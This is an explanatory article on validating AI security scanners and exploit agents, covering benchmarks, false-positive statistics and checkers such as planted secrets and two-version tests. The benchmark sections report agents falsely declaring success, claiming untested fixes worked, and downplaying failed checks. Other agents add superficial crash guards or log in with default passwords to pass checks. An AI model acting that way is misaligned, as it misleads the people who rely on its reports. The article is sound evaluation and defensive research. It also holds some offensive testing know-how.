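Comparing a program with itself is similar to a chemist testing purified water. The same idea works for attacks on a running program. Before concluding that an attack worked, the tester repeats it without the harmful part. Suppose an agent sends a website a request designed to make its database pause for five seconds, and the response takes five seconds. If an ordinary request to the same page also takes five seconds, the server is just slow.

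Dolan-Gavitt's agent, which had mistakenly read its own password file, would have failed such a check because it would have got the same file without contacting the server. For a library, the tester can replace the hostile input with a normal one and leave the rest of the test program unchanged. If the program still crashes, the bug may well be in the program itself.

Sham inputs are easy to run and catch false evidence that comes from the test setup. They don't help with a tool that only reads code. They also can't show whether a real effect matters, since an attack may change the server's behaviour in a way the developers intended.

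### How many controls are enough?

Five passes out of five sounds convincing, but a tool with a terrible FPR can manage it by luck. If a tool flags a share f of safe cases, the chance that it gets through n independent controls without a false alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Controls, with no false alarms | 95% upper bound on the FPR |
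|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The record of David and Gervais's agent is compatible with an FPR of up to 45%, or 63% if only the three harder controls count. For more than about 20 controls, 3 divided by n is a good approximation of this upper limit. In the earlier example of 10,000 functions with 10 real flaws, a tool with 90% recall needed an FPR of 0.1% for about half of its findings to be real. Showing an FPR that low takes about 3,000 controls with no false alarms.

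The bound also assumes that the controls are separate cases and resemble the code the tool will scan. Fort's 18 runs on the fixed FreeBSD file are 18 attempts at one control. They give some evidence of how consistent the models are on that file, but very little of how the scanner would perform on other fixed code.

With enough negative controls, a tester can do more than record a pass or a fail. Bots and colleagues describe a method from Schuemie and colleagues, who ran their analysis on dozens of negative controls (37 in one case and 67 in another) to see how large an effect it tended to show when there was none. They then compared the real result with the spread of those effects instead of with zero. The same reasoning applies to counts of findings. If a tool flags 5% of safe functions, a project of 10,000 functions with no flaws should give about 500 findings, and most such projects would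 fall between about 457 and 543 by chance. The 509 findings in the earlier example are within that range, so the total is no evidence that any of them is real, and someone has to check them individually.

### Clean with respect to what?

Nobody can write 3,000 good controls by hand, so a large set has to come from real projects, whose code no one can certify as free of flaws. The obvious remedy is to use code that experts have already searched thoroughly, and curl is about the best candidate. On his blog, daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg reported that in November 2024 curl's automatic tests and builds used more than nine days of processor time every day, on top of years of continuous fuzzing by Google.

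On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more problems in curl and that Codex Security, OpenAI's scanner, showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system on curl and submitted the 29 findings mentioned earlier. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that the curl team accepted six of them as vulnerabilities within days, all of LOW severity. The next release came with ten security advisories, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[SECURITY ADVISORIES] curl 8.22.0*.

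A tester who had used curl as a negative control that week would have scored the two empty lists as correct results, though they were misses, and AISLE's findings as false alarms, though they were real. Heavily audited code is still useful for testing a tool, because most of what a poor tool reports there will be wrong, but someone has to check whether each finding is real.

Fixed code has the same weakness on a smaller scale. In *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), an agent writes inputs meant to trigger a known flaw. If an input also crashes the fixed version, either the fix was incomplete or the agent has hit a different flaw. Similarly, Fort's scanner flagged another function in the same FreeBSD networking code as the Mythos flaw, and the maintainer confirmed a bug there. Anyone who had treated that code as clean after the fix would have counted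 this correct finding as a false positive.

A control can therefore be clean only with respect to a stated flaw. One option is to score only that flaw, as Fort did with the fixed file. This keeps the label reliable but leaves other false findings uncounted. The alternative is to check and count every finding. *SkillSecurer* did this with skills it called only "likely benign". Three experts independently reviewed every finding the tool reported on that set, and a majority vote decided whether each was a real vulnerability or a false positive. This takes far more work, and the experts can be wrong, but it measures the false alarms a user would receive.

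A negative control's label has to be specific enough for another person to check and, if it is wrong, disprove. "FreeBSD after the fix" is too vague to test. A better label is "in this version of this function, a network message cannot write past the end of the 128-byte space."

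## How can a finding be checked without asking a model?

Ordinary code can check a finding by trying the attack on the target. The model supplies an input, such as a file or a web request, and the checker runs the target on it and records what happens. A crash or a slow response can have many causes, so the checker also has to tie the effect to the claimed flaw. It can compare the program's response before and after a fix, or plant something in the target that only a successful attack could reach.

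### One proof, two versions

A tester can use the fixed version of a program to check a single proof of vulnerability, as well as to see whether a tool raises false alarms. To check a proof, the tester builds the vulnerable and fixed versions in the same way and runs the proof on each.

| Vulnerable version | Fixed version | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw triggers | Nothing happens | The proof triggers the flaw that the fix removed |
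| Flaw triggers | Flaw triggers | The fix is incomplete, or the proof triggers something else |
| Nothing happens | Nothing happens | The proof doesn't work |
| Nothing happens | Flaw triggers | The fix, or a change made with it, added a flaw |

For memory errors, a sanitizer checks whether an input triggers the flaw. Sanitizers are extra checks that a developer adds when building a program. If an input makes the program read past the end of a buffer, the sanitizer stops the program and reports where this happened.

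*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned this test into a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including curl. All came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, which keeps the input that crashed each program and records when that input stops causing a crash. Wang and colleagues searched the preceding day's changes for the fix, then ran the input on the versions just before and just after it to confirm that only the earlier one crashed. Half of the fixes changed seven lines or fewer, so the two versions usually differ in little besides the flaw.

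In the main task, called Level 1, the agent receives the vulnerable source code, a runnable copy of the program and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. It writes an input file, submits it, sees whether the program crashed, and tries again. It never sees the fixed version, so it can tell that the program crashed but not whether the described flaw caused it. The score is the share of cases in which the agent's input file crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

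According to the description, a function in GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program, did not check that a certain block in an image file was at least 5 bytes long. An agent running on GPT-4.1 found the function and built a small file with an empty block, which had no effect. When it tried a one-byte block, the sanitizer reported a read past the end of a buffer. The fix added the length check.

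The agent supplies only the input, and the benchmark supplies the program that reads it. This rules out one of the errors described earlier, where the crash comes from a bug in a test program the model wrote.

### What a CyberGym score measures

Scores have risen quickly. The 2025 version of Wang, Shi and colleagues' *CyberGym* reported a best result of 11.9%. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst. The August results below come from the leaderboard as quoted in *Ranked First on CyberGym*, an article by TrendAI, the company in first place.

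| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% |
| August 2026 | Microsoft's MDASH | 91.0% |
| August 2026 | TrendAI's AESIR | 97.0% |

The Microsoft entry may describe an older version. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) reports that in July the company announced a result of 95.95% for its own security model combined with GPT-5.4.

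These scores show how often a system can reproduce a flaw that has already been found and described. They don't measure false alarms, because every case in the benchmark has a flaw, so a tool that reported a vulnerability in every piece of code it read could still score 97%. In the formula for precision, the base rate p is 1, which makes the false-alarm term, f·(1 − p), zero whatever the tool's false positive rate.

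CyberGym's scoring also gives an agent that falsely claims success the same zero as one that admits failure. Wang and colleagues list premature or incorrect declarations of success among the agents' recurring errors. A tester could count how often agents still report success when given the fixed version with the old description, but the benchmark's score doesn't include such a test.

TrendAI's system shows how specialised reproduction can become. About 30% of its proofs used no language model. For these, the system altered inputs that had worked on related flaws, drawing on a store of more than 15,500, and its developers refined it over 60 rounds. This is an efficient way to reproduce a described flaw in a familiar file format, but it gives a buyer little idea of what the system would report on unlabelled code. TrendAI calls false positives the usual failure of AI vulnerability scanners and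 has a separate stage for removing them, which the 97% figure doesn't measure.

Small differences between scores near the top of a benchmark mean little. According to depthfirst, some of the remaining failures come from mismatches between a description and its fix, or from constraints of the test setup, so the gap between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark. The company wants the industry to adopt harder tests and also measure false positives per confirmed issue. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* similarly reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid that Mythos was much better at developing working attacks.

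Without the description, GPT-4.1's success rate in the CyberGym paper fell from 9.4% to 3.5%. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark from the same research group, gave agents only a project's source code and the means to build it, for 920 flaws in 139 projects. Each agent had to find a flaw, prove it and write a fix. A case has to pass each check to reach the next.

| System | Proof crashes the program | Agent's fix stops that crash and passes the developers' tests | The fix also stops the crash recorded by OSS-Fuzz |
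|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Each case in the first three rows had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes. The large drop in the last column comes from cases where the agent found and fixed a flaw other than the recorded one. Shi and colleagues count these as successes because the agent found a real crash and fixed it. GPT-5.4, which handled the hardest work in the Microsoft system that scored 95.95%, found and fixed the recorded flaw in only 22.2% of cases here. The budgets and surrounding systems differ, so removing the description doesn't explain the whole gap.

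The agent's own fix provides the "after" version in this design, so the test works even when nobody has fixed the flaw yet. But an agent can stop a crash without removing its cause. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the fixes only added a guard where the program crashed, and these still passed every check.

A review of 200 runs by Claude Opus 4.5 found that some agents claimed a fix worked without testing it, or emphasised successful steps and played down failed checks. This did not affect the score, which depended only on what happened when the code ran.

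### Proofs that still work after the fix

A proof that crashes both versions fails the test, but it may have exposed a previously unknown vulnerability. Wang and colleagues collected 759 proofs that crashed the fixed version, from 60 projects. Of these, 35 also crashed the newest version of the software. After removing duplicates and tracing the causes by hand, they found 9 such vulnerabilities, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

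Other proofs showed that a fix was incomplete. Wang and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases in 15 projects by comparing the crash reports from the two versions. They then replaced each "fixed" version with a later one that had removed the flaw. Before that correction, an agent could have reproduced the right flaw and received no credit, because the "fixed" version still contained it.

The same thing happened in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation*, whose agent crashed the vulnerable program in 130 of 203 cases taken from CyberGym. It also produced 32 proofs that crashed the fixed version. The main reason seems to be that, after each failed attempt, the agent received feedback on which parts of the code its input had reached. It kept trying to reach more code, some of which had other flaws. The figure of 130 is based on crashes in the vulnerable version. If it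 includes all 32 proofs that crashed the fixed version, the two-version rule would lower the count to 98.

The 2025 version of CyberGym counted a crash in the fixed program as a second kind of success, while the 2026 version accepts only proofs that crash the vulnerable program and not the fixed one. The stricter rule suits a benchmark, where each case should measure one thing, but a finding gate that used it would discard new vulnerabilities. When a proof crashes the fixed program, a gate can instead run it on the newest version and, if it still works, pass it to a person to find out why.

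Wang and colleagues deliberately ran an open-ended search, in which they had agents search the latest versions of 431 projects without telling them what to look for. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which a manual review reduced to 22 distinct new vulnerabilities, and GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which came down to 7. Four vulnerabilities were on both lists. The sanitizer had confirmed every crash, but people still had to work out how many different flaws caused them.

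### The same test for smart contracts

Sanitizers detect memory errors and some kinds of undefined behaviour, but usually not errors in a program's logic. The two-version test can still work for logic errors if something other than a sanitizer defines success. Andersson's *Patches as Correctness Oracles in Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (2026) describes how this works for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money.

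Andersson and three colleagues built PoCo, an agent that writes proofs for flaws that an auditor has described. Each proof is a small test program that sets up a situation, carries out the attack and checks a condition that must be true if the attack worked, for example that the attacker's balance has grown. The agent also writes this check, so it could produce a test that passes whatever the contract does. The two-version rule would reject such a test because it would also pass on the fixed contract.

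PoCo wrote correct proofs for 17 of 23 flaws with a budget of $3 per flaw. The sample is small, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 52% to 90%.

The sample is small because the researchers accepted only code changes that fixed the flaw and did nothing else. In one, the developers added a single line requiring that the address given for a token contain code. The researchers left out another flaw because its fix came with 1,630 added lines and 1,800 deleted ones, so a proof might stop working for reasons unrelated to the flaw. For the same reason, they did not count a proof as correct just because it failed to compile against the fixed contract.

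A proof can still pass this test without showing any harm. If an attack has three steps and the fix blocks the first, a proof that carries out only that step will work on the old contract and fail on the new one. Andersson and colleagues compared PoCo's proofs by hand with those that human auditors had written, where these existed, and found no proof that passed without showing harm.

A1, another system for smart contracts, requires the agent to end up with more money than it started with, a check that needs no fix. Andersson considers this hard to fake, but it misses every flaw that moves no money, such as one that locks users out.

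### Secrets that only an attacker could read

Most software has no equivalent of a bank balance to check, and a newly found flaw has no fix to compare against. XBOW's checkers, which Dolan-Gavitt described in his 2025 talk, instead use a long random string, placed in the target before the attack where an outsider should not be able to read it. If the agent returns the string, it got past a protection.

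| Where the secret is | What an agent shows by returning it |
|---|---|
| In a file on the server, outside the website's folders | It can read the server's files or run commands there |
| In the application's database | It can run its own database commands |
| On a web server inside the target's private network | It can make the target send requests for it |
| In another user's private profile or an administrators' page | The application doesn't enforce its access rules |

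An agent that mistakenly reads a file on its own machine won't find the secret string there and can't guess it. Code compares the two strings, so a convincing report doesn't affect the result.

Software can plant the first three kinds of secret automatically, which allows large-scale testing. XBOW ranked about 25 million collections of software on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run programs, by how likely they were to be realistic web applications. It then planted secrets in the chosen programs and attacked each program 100 times per type of flaw, for up to four types.

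With so many attempts, even a checker that rarely makes mistakes could produce a false finding. If it wrongly accepted one failed attempt in 1,000, the chance of at least one false finding over 400 attempts on a sound program would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. Random strings make such errors negligible, since the chance of guessing one is practically zero.

At the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities. Dolan-Gavitt said 22 CVE numbers had been issued and 154 were pending, which adds up to 176, two more than the number of reports. About 650 more issues were waiting to be reported, because finding maintainers and sending reports turned out to be harder to automate than the search. With most of the CVE numbers pending, these counts can't establish the system's precision, so they can't confirm the "zero false positives" in the talk's title.

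One finding, CVE-2025-27888, was in the database software Apache Druid. Druid built a web address by joining pieces of text, which let the agent redirect a request to the private web server that held the secret. In the project management program Redmine, the agent found a way around the access rules. For that test, a person had to decide where in the application to put the secrets.

### Evidence that the checker measures again

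XBOW can't plant anything in a system that belongs to someone else, such as a company that pays outsiders for vulnerability reports. There, the agent has to provide evidence that the checker can independently reproduce.

For a suspected SQL injection, the checker takes two web requests from the agent, one that should make the database pause for one second and one that should make it pause for five. It then sends both itself and checks whether the response times differ by about four seconds, ignoring any timings the agent reports. The agent's work includes encoding the requests in whatever form the website expects, which a traditional scanner might not manage.

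Cross-site scripting accounted for about half of the Docker Hub reports. The agent submits a web address, and the checker opens it in an automated browser to test whether the injected script runs on the target's own site.

The check for cache poisoning has a negative control built into it. Many websites keep a stored copy of each page, called a cache, and send it to later visitors. An attacker may be able to send an unusual request that makes the site return an error, and get that error stored in place of the page. Everyone who then asks for the page receives the error. The checker works in three steps:

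1. It sends the ordinary request ten times to establish a baseline, and discards the case if the responses vary.
2. It sends the altered request, which should return an error.
3. It sends the ordinary request again, which should now return the stored error.

Without the baseline, a page that sometimes fails on its own could look like a successful attack. The checker adds a random value to its requests so that the error is stored separately and real visitors don't receive it.

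### Proving that an attack ran code

Some benchmarks require the agent to take control of the target as well as show that a flaw exists. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an input that triggers a known flaw and asks them to turn it into an attack that runs code with rights the attacker should not have. Its 898 cases cover ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the Linux kernel. Each target generates a new secret that the agent can reach only by running code with those rights.

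The secret proves that the agent broke in, but not how, since the agent might have found an easier flaw in the same program or copied a published attack. Wang, Schiller and colleagues therefore have a second agent read the record of the attempt and decide whether it used the intended flaw, and they count a case only if it passes both checks.

This brings a model back into the check, but only to judge which flaw the attack used. If the judge is wrong, the wrong flaw may get the credit, but the secret still shows that an attack worked. The two-version test could be a poor substitute here because many attacks of this kind depend on exactly where things sit in memory, so an attack might fail on a rebuilt program simply because something moved.

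With two hours per case and standard defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 cases (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (about 13%). Stronger models have since come out. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym.

CatastropheBench tests agents on software with no known flaws, and nobody knows whether it contains one they could use. *Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026) explains that agents receive the current release of widely used software, such as the web server nginx or the browser Firefox, with its source code but no internet access.

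Each time a target starts, the harness generates new random values that only the administrator account can read. To score, the agent must make the target run a small program that prints one of these values and writes it to a log inside the target. The agent returns the printed value, and the harness compares it with the log. An attacker who could only read files could not create the log entry, and a value saved from an earlier run would no longer match. The harness then repeats the same attack, without the model's help, on at least one other build of the same software. An attack that works only because of a quirk of the first build gets no credit.

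In Valentine, the score should remain at zero, and any confirmed success counts as a live, unknown vulnerability. If one occurred, the operators would stop broad testing, reproduce the attack with new values, look for leaks in the check, and contact the software's makers before anyone else.

A zero can also come from a broken test, so the harness counts failures of the agent separately from failures to build or start a target. Its developers test the checker on practice targets that never count towards the score, much like the positive controls in the previous section. Even a sound zero shows only that the agents tested failed to run code on those versions in the time allowed.

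An all-or-nothing test gives no credit to an agent that gets halfway. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the AI security lab Irregular, places secrets at intermediate steps as well as at the end, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026). For example, a phone's browser should not be able to tell which other apps are installed. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits. These mechanical checks provide only part of the score, and human experts and a scoring agent assess the rest of the attempt.

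### What these checks accept and what they miss

Dolan-Gavitt describes three cases in which an agent passed one of XBOW's checks without finding a real flaw, because the check left out a condition that a genuine attack would have to meet. He considers planted secrets fairly robust against this. Checks on targets where XBOW can plant nothing are more prone to such false passes. Even a planted secret is good evidence only if the agent can't get it without exploiting a flaw, so XBOW had to change default passwords to stop agents from "solving" a target by logging in as its administrator.

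A check that reliably confirms an agent has read a planted secret can still pass intended behaviour as a vulnerability. For example, many applications for home storage devices deliberately let their users read any file on the device. An agent that returns a secret from such a device has only used the product as designed, but it passes because the check is based on the assumption that nobody should be able to read that file.

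Flaws in access rules are hard to check because the checker has to know who is allowed to see what, which differs between applications. A person can work this out and plant secrets in the right places, as XBOW did with Redmine, but that takes time for every new target. Planted secrets also help only with flaws that expose information. If an online shop lets a customer use the same voucher twice, no secret leaks, so someone has to write a check for that particular rule. Memory errors are the easiest case, because a sanitizer can recognise a bad read in any program.

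A stricter check also misses more real flaws. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of checking for a flaw that lets an attacker read files on a server. A lenient checker could accept a single request that returns the server's password file, while a stricter one could demand a script that returns any file the checker names. The stricter check is much harder to satisfy by accident, but it rejects a real flaw that exposes only some files.

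A strict check can reject real flaws along with false findings. The earlier tool made 9 true findings and about 500 false ones in 10,000 functions. A check that confirmed two-thirds of the true findings and one in 1,000 of the false ones would leave 6 true findings and, on average, half a false one. Precision would rise from 1.8% to about 92%, but 3 of the 9 real flaws would go unreported. A volunteer maintainer would probably welcome that trade. A company searching its own software might prefer to keep the unconfirmed candidates in a separate list and have its engineers review the most serious ones.

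## Can models tell vulnerable code from safe code that looks dangerous?

A working attack can confirm a flaw, but a failed attack doesn't show that the code is safe, because a better one might have succeeded. So a person or a model often still has to read the code and judge it. In Fort's test on one FreeBSD function, models flagged the fixed version in 12 of 18 runs. Larger tests compare vulnerable and fixed code over hundreds or thousands of cases, and most models do badly when they get a single look at the code. Agents that can search the rest of the project do much better on some of these tests, but they also dismiss real flaws.

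### Scoring in pairs

A paired test uses a vulnerable function and the same function after its developers fixed it. The model judges each version separately and passes only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the fixed one.

*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) introduced VulnPatchPairs, an early dataset of this kind. It contains about 26,200 C functions from the video software FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU, half labelled vulnerable and half their fixed versions. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset with 5,480 pairs in which the two versions share at least 80% of their text. It also introduced the pair scoring described above, which several later benchmarks adopted.

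Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when vulnerabilities are rare. PrimeVul's full test set has 25,911 functions, of which 695 are vulnerable. A program that called every function safe would score 97.3% without finding a single flaw, and none of the five models that Ding and colleagues trained did better. One of them, StarCoder2, had 97.1% accuracy after training on an older dataset, but it correctly judged fewer than 1% of the pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version.

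### Models that flag almost everything

If half of the test cases are vulnerable, a tool gains nothing by calling everything safe, but it can do well on some measures by calling everything vulnerable. Researchers often report a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*AEGIS* (2026) illustrates the problem with 435 of PrimeVul's pairs. A tool that flags every function has a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67, from 100% recall and 50% precision, even though its false positive rate (FPR) is 100%.

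Some recent models get their F1 in nearly the same way, as Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, show. They gave seven models 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, asked for three verdicts on each function and took the majority. Four of the models did as follows:

| Model | Pair correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Correct minus reversed | F1 |
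|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 points | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 points | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 points | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 points | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models, but it flagged both versions in 82% of the pairs, and a tool that flagged everything would get about the same F1. Across six sets of pairs, F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions (rank correlation 0.86) but barely with the share it got right (0.16).

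To separate a model's ability to recognize vulnerable code from its tendency to flag code, Cichoń and Dmitruk compare each model with a hypothetical tool that ignores the code and flags any function with probability p. It flags both versions with probability p² and clears both with probability (1 − p)². It judges the pair correctly with probability p(1 − p), and reverses the two labels equally often. With p at 0.5, it would judge 25% of pairs correctly, better than 65 of the 68 models they tested. With p at 0.9, it would judge only 9% correctly.

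Subtracting the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct pairs gives zero for this tool whatever p is, so a result above zero means the model responded to the change in the code. The difference also equals recall minus the FPR. Recall is the share of pairs in which the model flagged the vulnerable version (correct plus both flagged), and the FPR is the share in which it flagged the fixed version (reversed plus both flagged), so the pairs with both flagged cancel out.

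Some older results look different when we subtract the pairs a model reverses, calling the vulnerable version safe and the safe version vulnerable, from the pairs it gets right. In 2024, GPT-4 judged 12.9% of PrimeVul's test pairs correctly, against 22.7% for random guessing, and Ding and colleagues concluded that it was no better than a guess. But GPT-4 reversed only 8.3% of pairs, while random guessing reversed 24.7%. The difference is 4.6 points for GPT-4 and about −2 for guessing, so GPT-4 had a little skill. It scored low mainly because it flagged both versions as vulnerable more than half the time.

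For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was too close to zero to rule out that the model had no skill. Most of the 68 were open models with at most 36 billion parameters, small by current standards. Sixty-four gave both versions the same verdict more often than they would have if they had judged each version independently, which suggests that their verdicts depended mostly on the code the two versions share.

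Some evidence suggests that models detect more than their verdicts show. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the numbers a model computes internally while reading a function. When the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function were nearly equal in length, the probe typically ranked the vulnerable one as more suspicious 78% of the time. For the six models where they compared the probe directly with written verdicts, the verdicts scored only 50–57% across all pairs, regardless of length. However, the probe seems to have learned to recognise code that fixes typically add, such as a new check. It did little better than chance on pairs where the fix removed code.

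Length also helps identify the fixed version, which was the longer one in 87.5% of the pairs. A rule that always called the shorter version vulnerable would beat every model in the table without reading any code, but it requires comparing the two versions side by side, which the models could not do.

Low pair scores sometimes result from missing context rather than a weak model. Whether a function is safe can depend on checks elsewhere in the program, and nobody could decide those pairs from one function alone. Cichoń and Dmitruk did not measure how well people would do. A good pair score also does not mean that a model will raise few false alarms on a whole project. *PatchCon* (2026) trains models on such pairs and improves their scores, but acknowledges that its false positives on ordinary functions remain unmeasured.

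### AWS's Deception Benchmark

In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released the Deception Benchmark, which uses purpose-built cases rather than past fixes. AWS describes it as the first benchmark to measure whether AI can tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms, although paired datasets had tested much the same ability since 2023. The new benchmark adds safe samples designed to mislead models and cases in which the protection lies outside the code.

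According to AWS's *The state of AI for security*, the benchmark has 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, covering more than 70 CWE categories. Only 9,695 of them count towards the score, and about half of these are vulnerable. The other 5,127 are mixed in unmarked. AWS publishes the samples but not the answers, so anyone who wants a score has to send in predictions. This makes it harder to train a model on the answers, but outsiders can't check the labels.

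The 6,988 code-level samples, one of two types of scored sample, come in vulnerable and safe variants that differ by a subtle fix. One example is a small web application, written with the Python toolkit Flask, that uses a person's input to look something up in a database. A vulnerable variant might paste the input into the text of the query, which allows SQL injection. The safe variant sends the query and the input separately, so the database treats the input only as a value to look up. A tool that only checks whether user input reaches a query would flag both variants.

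The 2,707 environment-gated samples use the same code in different environments. The benchmark labels code only by whether an attacker could exploit it as deployed. Suppose an application fetches any web address a user gives it, so an attacker could make it contact private servers on the company's network. Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, lets administrators set a network policy listing the connections an application may open. If the policy blocks the private servers, the attack fails and the sample is labeled safe, but without the policy the same code is vulnerable.

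AWS generated samples, tried them on frontier models, made the easy ones harder and repeated the process. It dropped any sample that a model still got right easily. This took tens of billions of tokens (the units of text that models process).

Selecting cases that models get wrong also tends to select mislabeled ones, so the labels needed careful checking. Several reviewers examined each label without seeing one another's verdicts or the original reasoning. Disagreements went to another round that considered the original reasoning, and then to people if necessary. AWS repeated this until reviewers disputed fewer than 3% of the scored samples.

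AWS moved disputed samples to the unscored set and never changed their labels, so the review could not introduce new wrong labels. It could still miss a wrong label that every reviewer accepted. People then checked 100 random scored samples and found no errors. By the formula for controls without a false alarm, this is compatible with up to about 3% of the labels being wrong, which is small compared with the models' error rates.

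### What the 12 models did

AWS tested 12 models from five providers with two kinds of prompt. The direct prompt asked for a verdict. The proof-of-exploit prompt asked the model to show that an attacker could exploit the flaw, but the model had to do this in writing, without running anything. Five of the models illustrate the range:

| Model | Direct: FPR | Direct: FNR | Proof: FPR | Proof: FNR |
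|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |

With direct prompts, the 12 models caught 95–100% of the vulnerable samples but also flagged 41–99% of the safe ones. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest false positive rate at 41.5%, and the next lowest was 74.7%. Asking for proof cut every model's false positive rate by 17 to 74 percentage points, but the models then missed 7–44% of the real flaws. The environment-gated samples were harder still, because models often flagged the code and ignored the network policy supplied with it.

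AWS considers false positive and false negative rates below 10% the minimum for production use, though the right limit depends on how rare real flaws are. No configuration met the false positive limit. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, at 10.1%.

Asking for proof seems mainly to have made some models more reluctant to report a flaw. Llama got better at telling the samples apart, as its recall minus its FPR rose from 14.7 to 45.6 points, but it also went from missing almost nothing to missing 44% of the flaws. Claude Opus 5 was already much better than Llama at separating the two kinds of sample with the direct prompt, and its figure rose only from 53.3 to 58.3. For Claude Opus 5, asking for proof mostly led to fewer false alarms but more missed flaws.

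The precision of GPT-5.4's findings with the proof prompt depends on how many of the cases are vulnerable. If 500 of 1,000 cases are vulnerable, the model finds 332 of them and raises about 50 false alarms, so 87% of its findings are correct. If only 10 are vulnerable, it finds about 7 and raises about 100 false alarms, and precision falls to about 6%.

AWS deliberately made its samples harder than ordinary code, so the 6% is not a forecast for ordinary software. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 safe programs. If a tester kept only those 100, the model's FPR on the resulting test would be 100%. AWS rewrote samples as well as dropping them, and it used more than one model, but its method also pushes error rates up. The method also disadvantages any model that AWS used for the hardening, so the benchmark is a weak basis for ranking models.

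A model's FPR can depend heavily on the test. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 95.7% of AWS's safe samples with the direct prompt, but only about 55% of the fixed functions in Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs. Different prompts may account for some of the difference. The results also don't cover the newest models. AWS's post mentions OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but its table has no result for it.

### Does a single look understate real systems?

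AWS's test is open to the objection that it was unrealistic, because it did not let models open other files, run the program or try the attack, as real systems do. AWS accepts that systems with tools and several validation steps are a different case, which it did not measure. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* also warns against reading the results as a measure of complete security products.

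Other results support the objection. *Revelio* (2026) describes a system in which cheaper models suggest possible memory errors and stronger models try to write a proof of vulnerability for each. The paper reports zero false positives because it counts only proofs that trigger a sanitizer. The method covers only memory errors in C and C++.

Systems that can't run code also gain from a more elaborate design. *MAVUL* (Li, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) has one agent look up the functions that call the code or that it calls, while another agent criticises its conclusions. The system's pair score was more than 62% higher than the average of two earlier multi-agent systems. This gain is relative, so a score of 20% raised by 62% would still leave two-thirds of the pairs wrong. According to Cichoń and Dmitruk, the best published result on PrimeVul's pairs is 64%, from a group of agents that first write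 down how the code is supposed to behave. The best result from a single untuned model on any of the public sets of pairs is about 22%.

AWS replies that running code can confirm a flaw, since a working attack shows the flaw is real, but "judging that code is safe has no such oracle", meaning no test that gives the right answer. AWS argues that extra steps then only repeat the same judgement, so if a model can't tell a working protection from a broken one in a single pass, more passes won't supply the missing knowledge.

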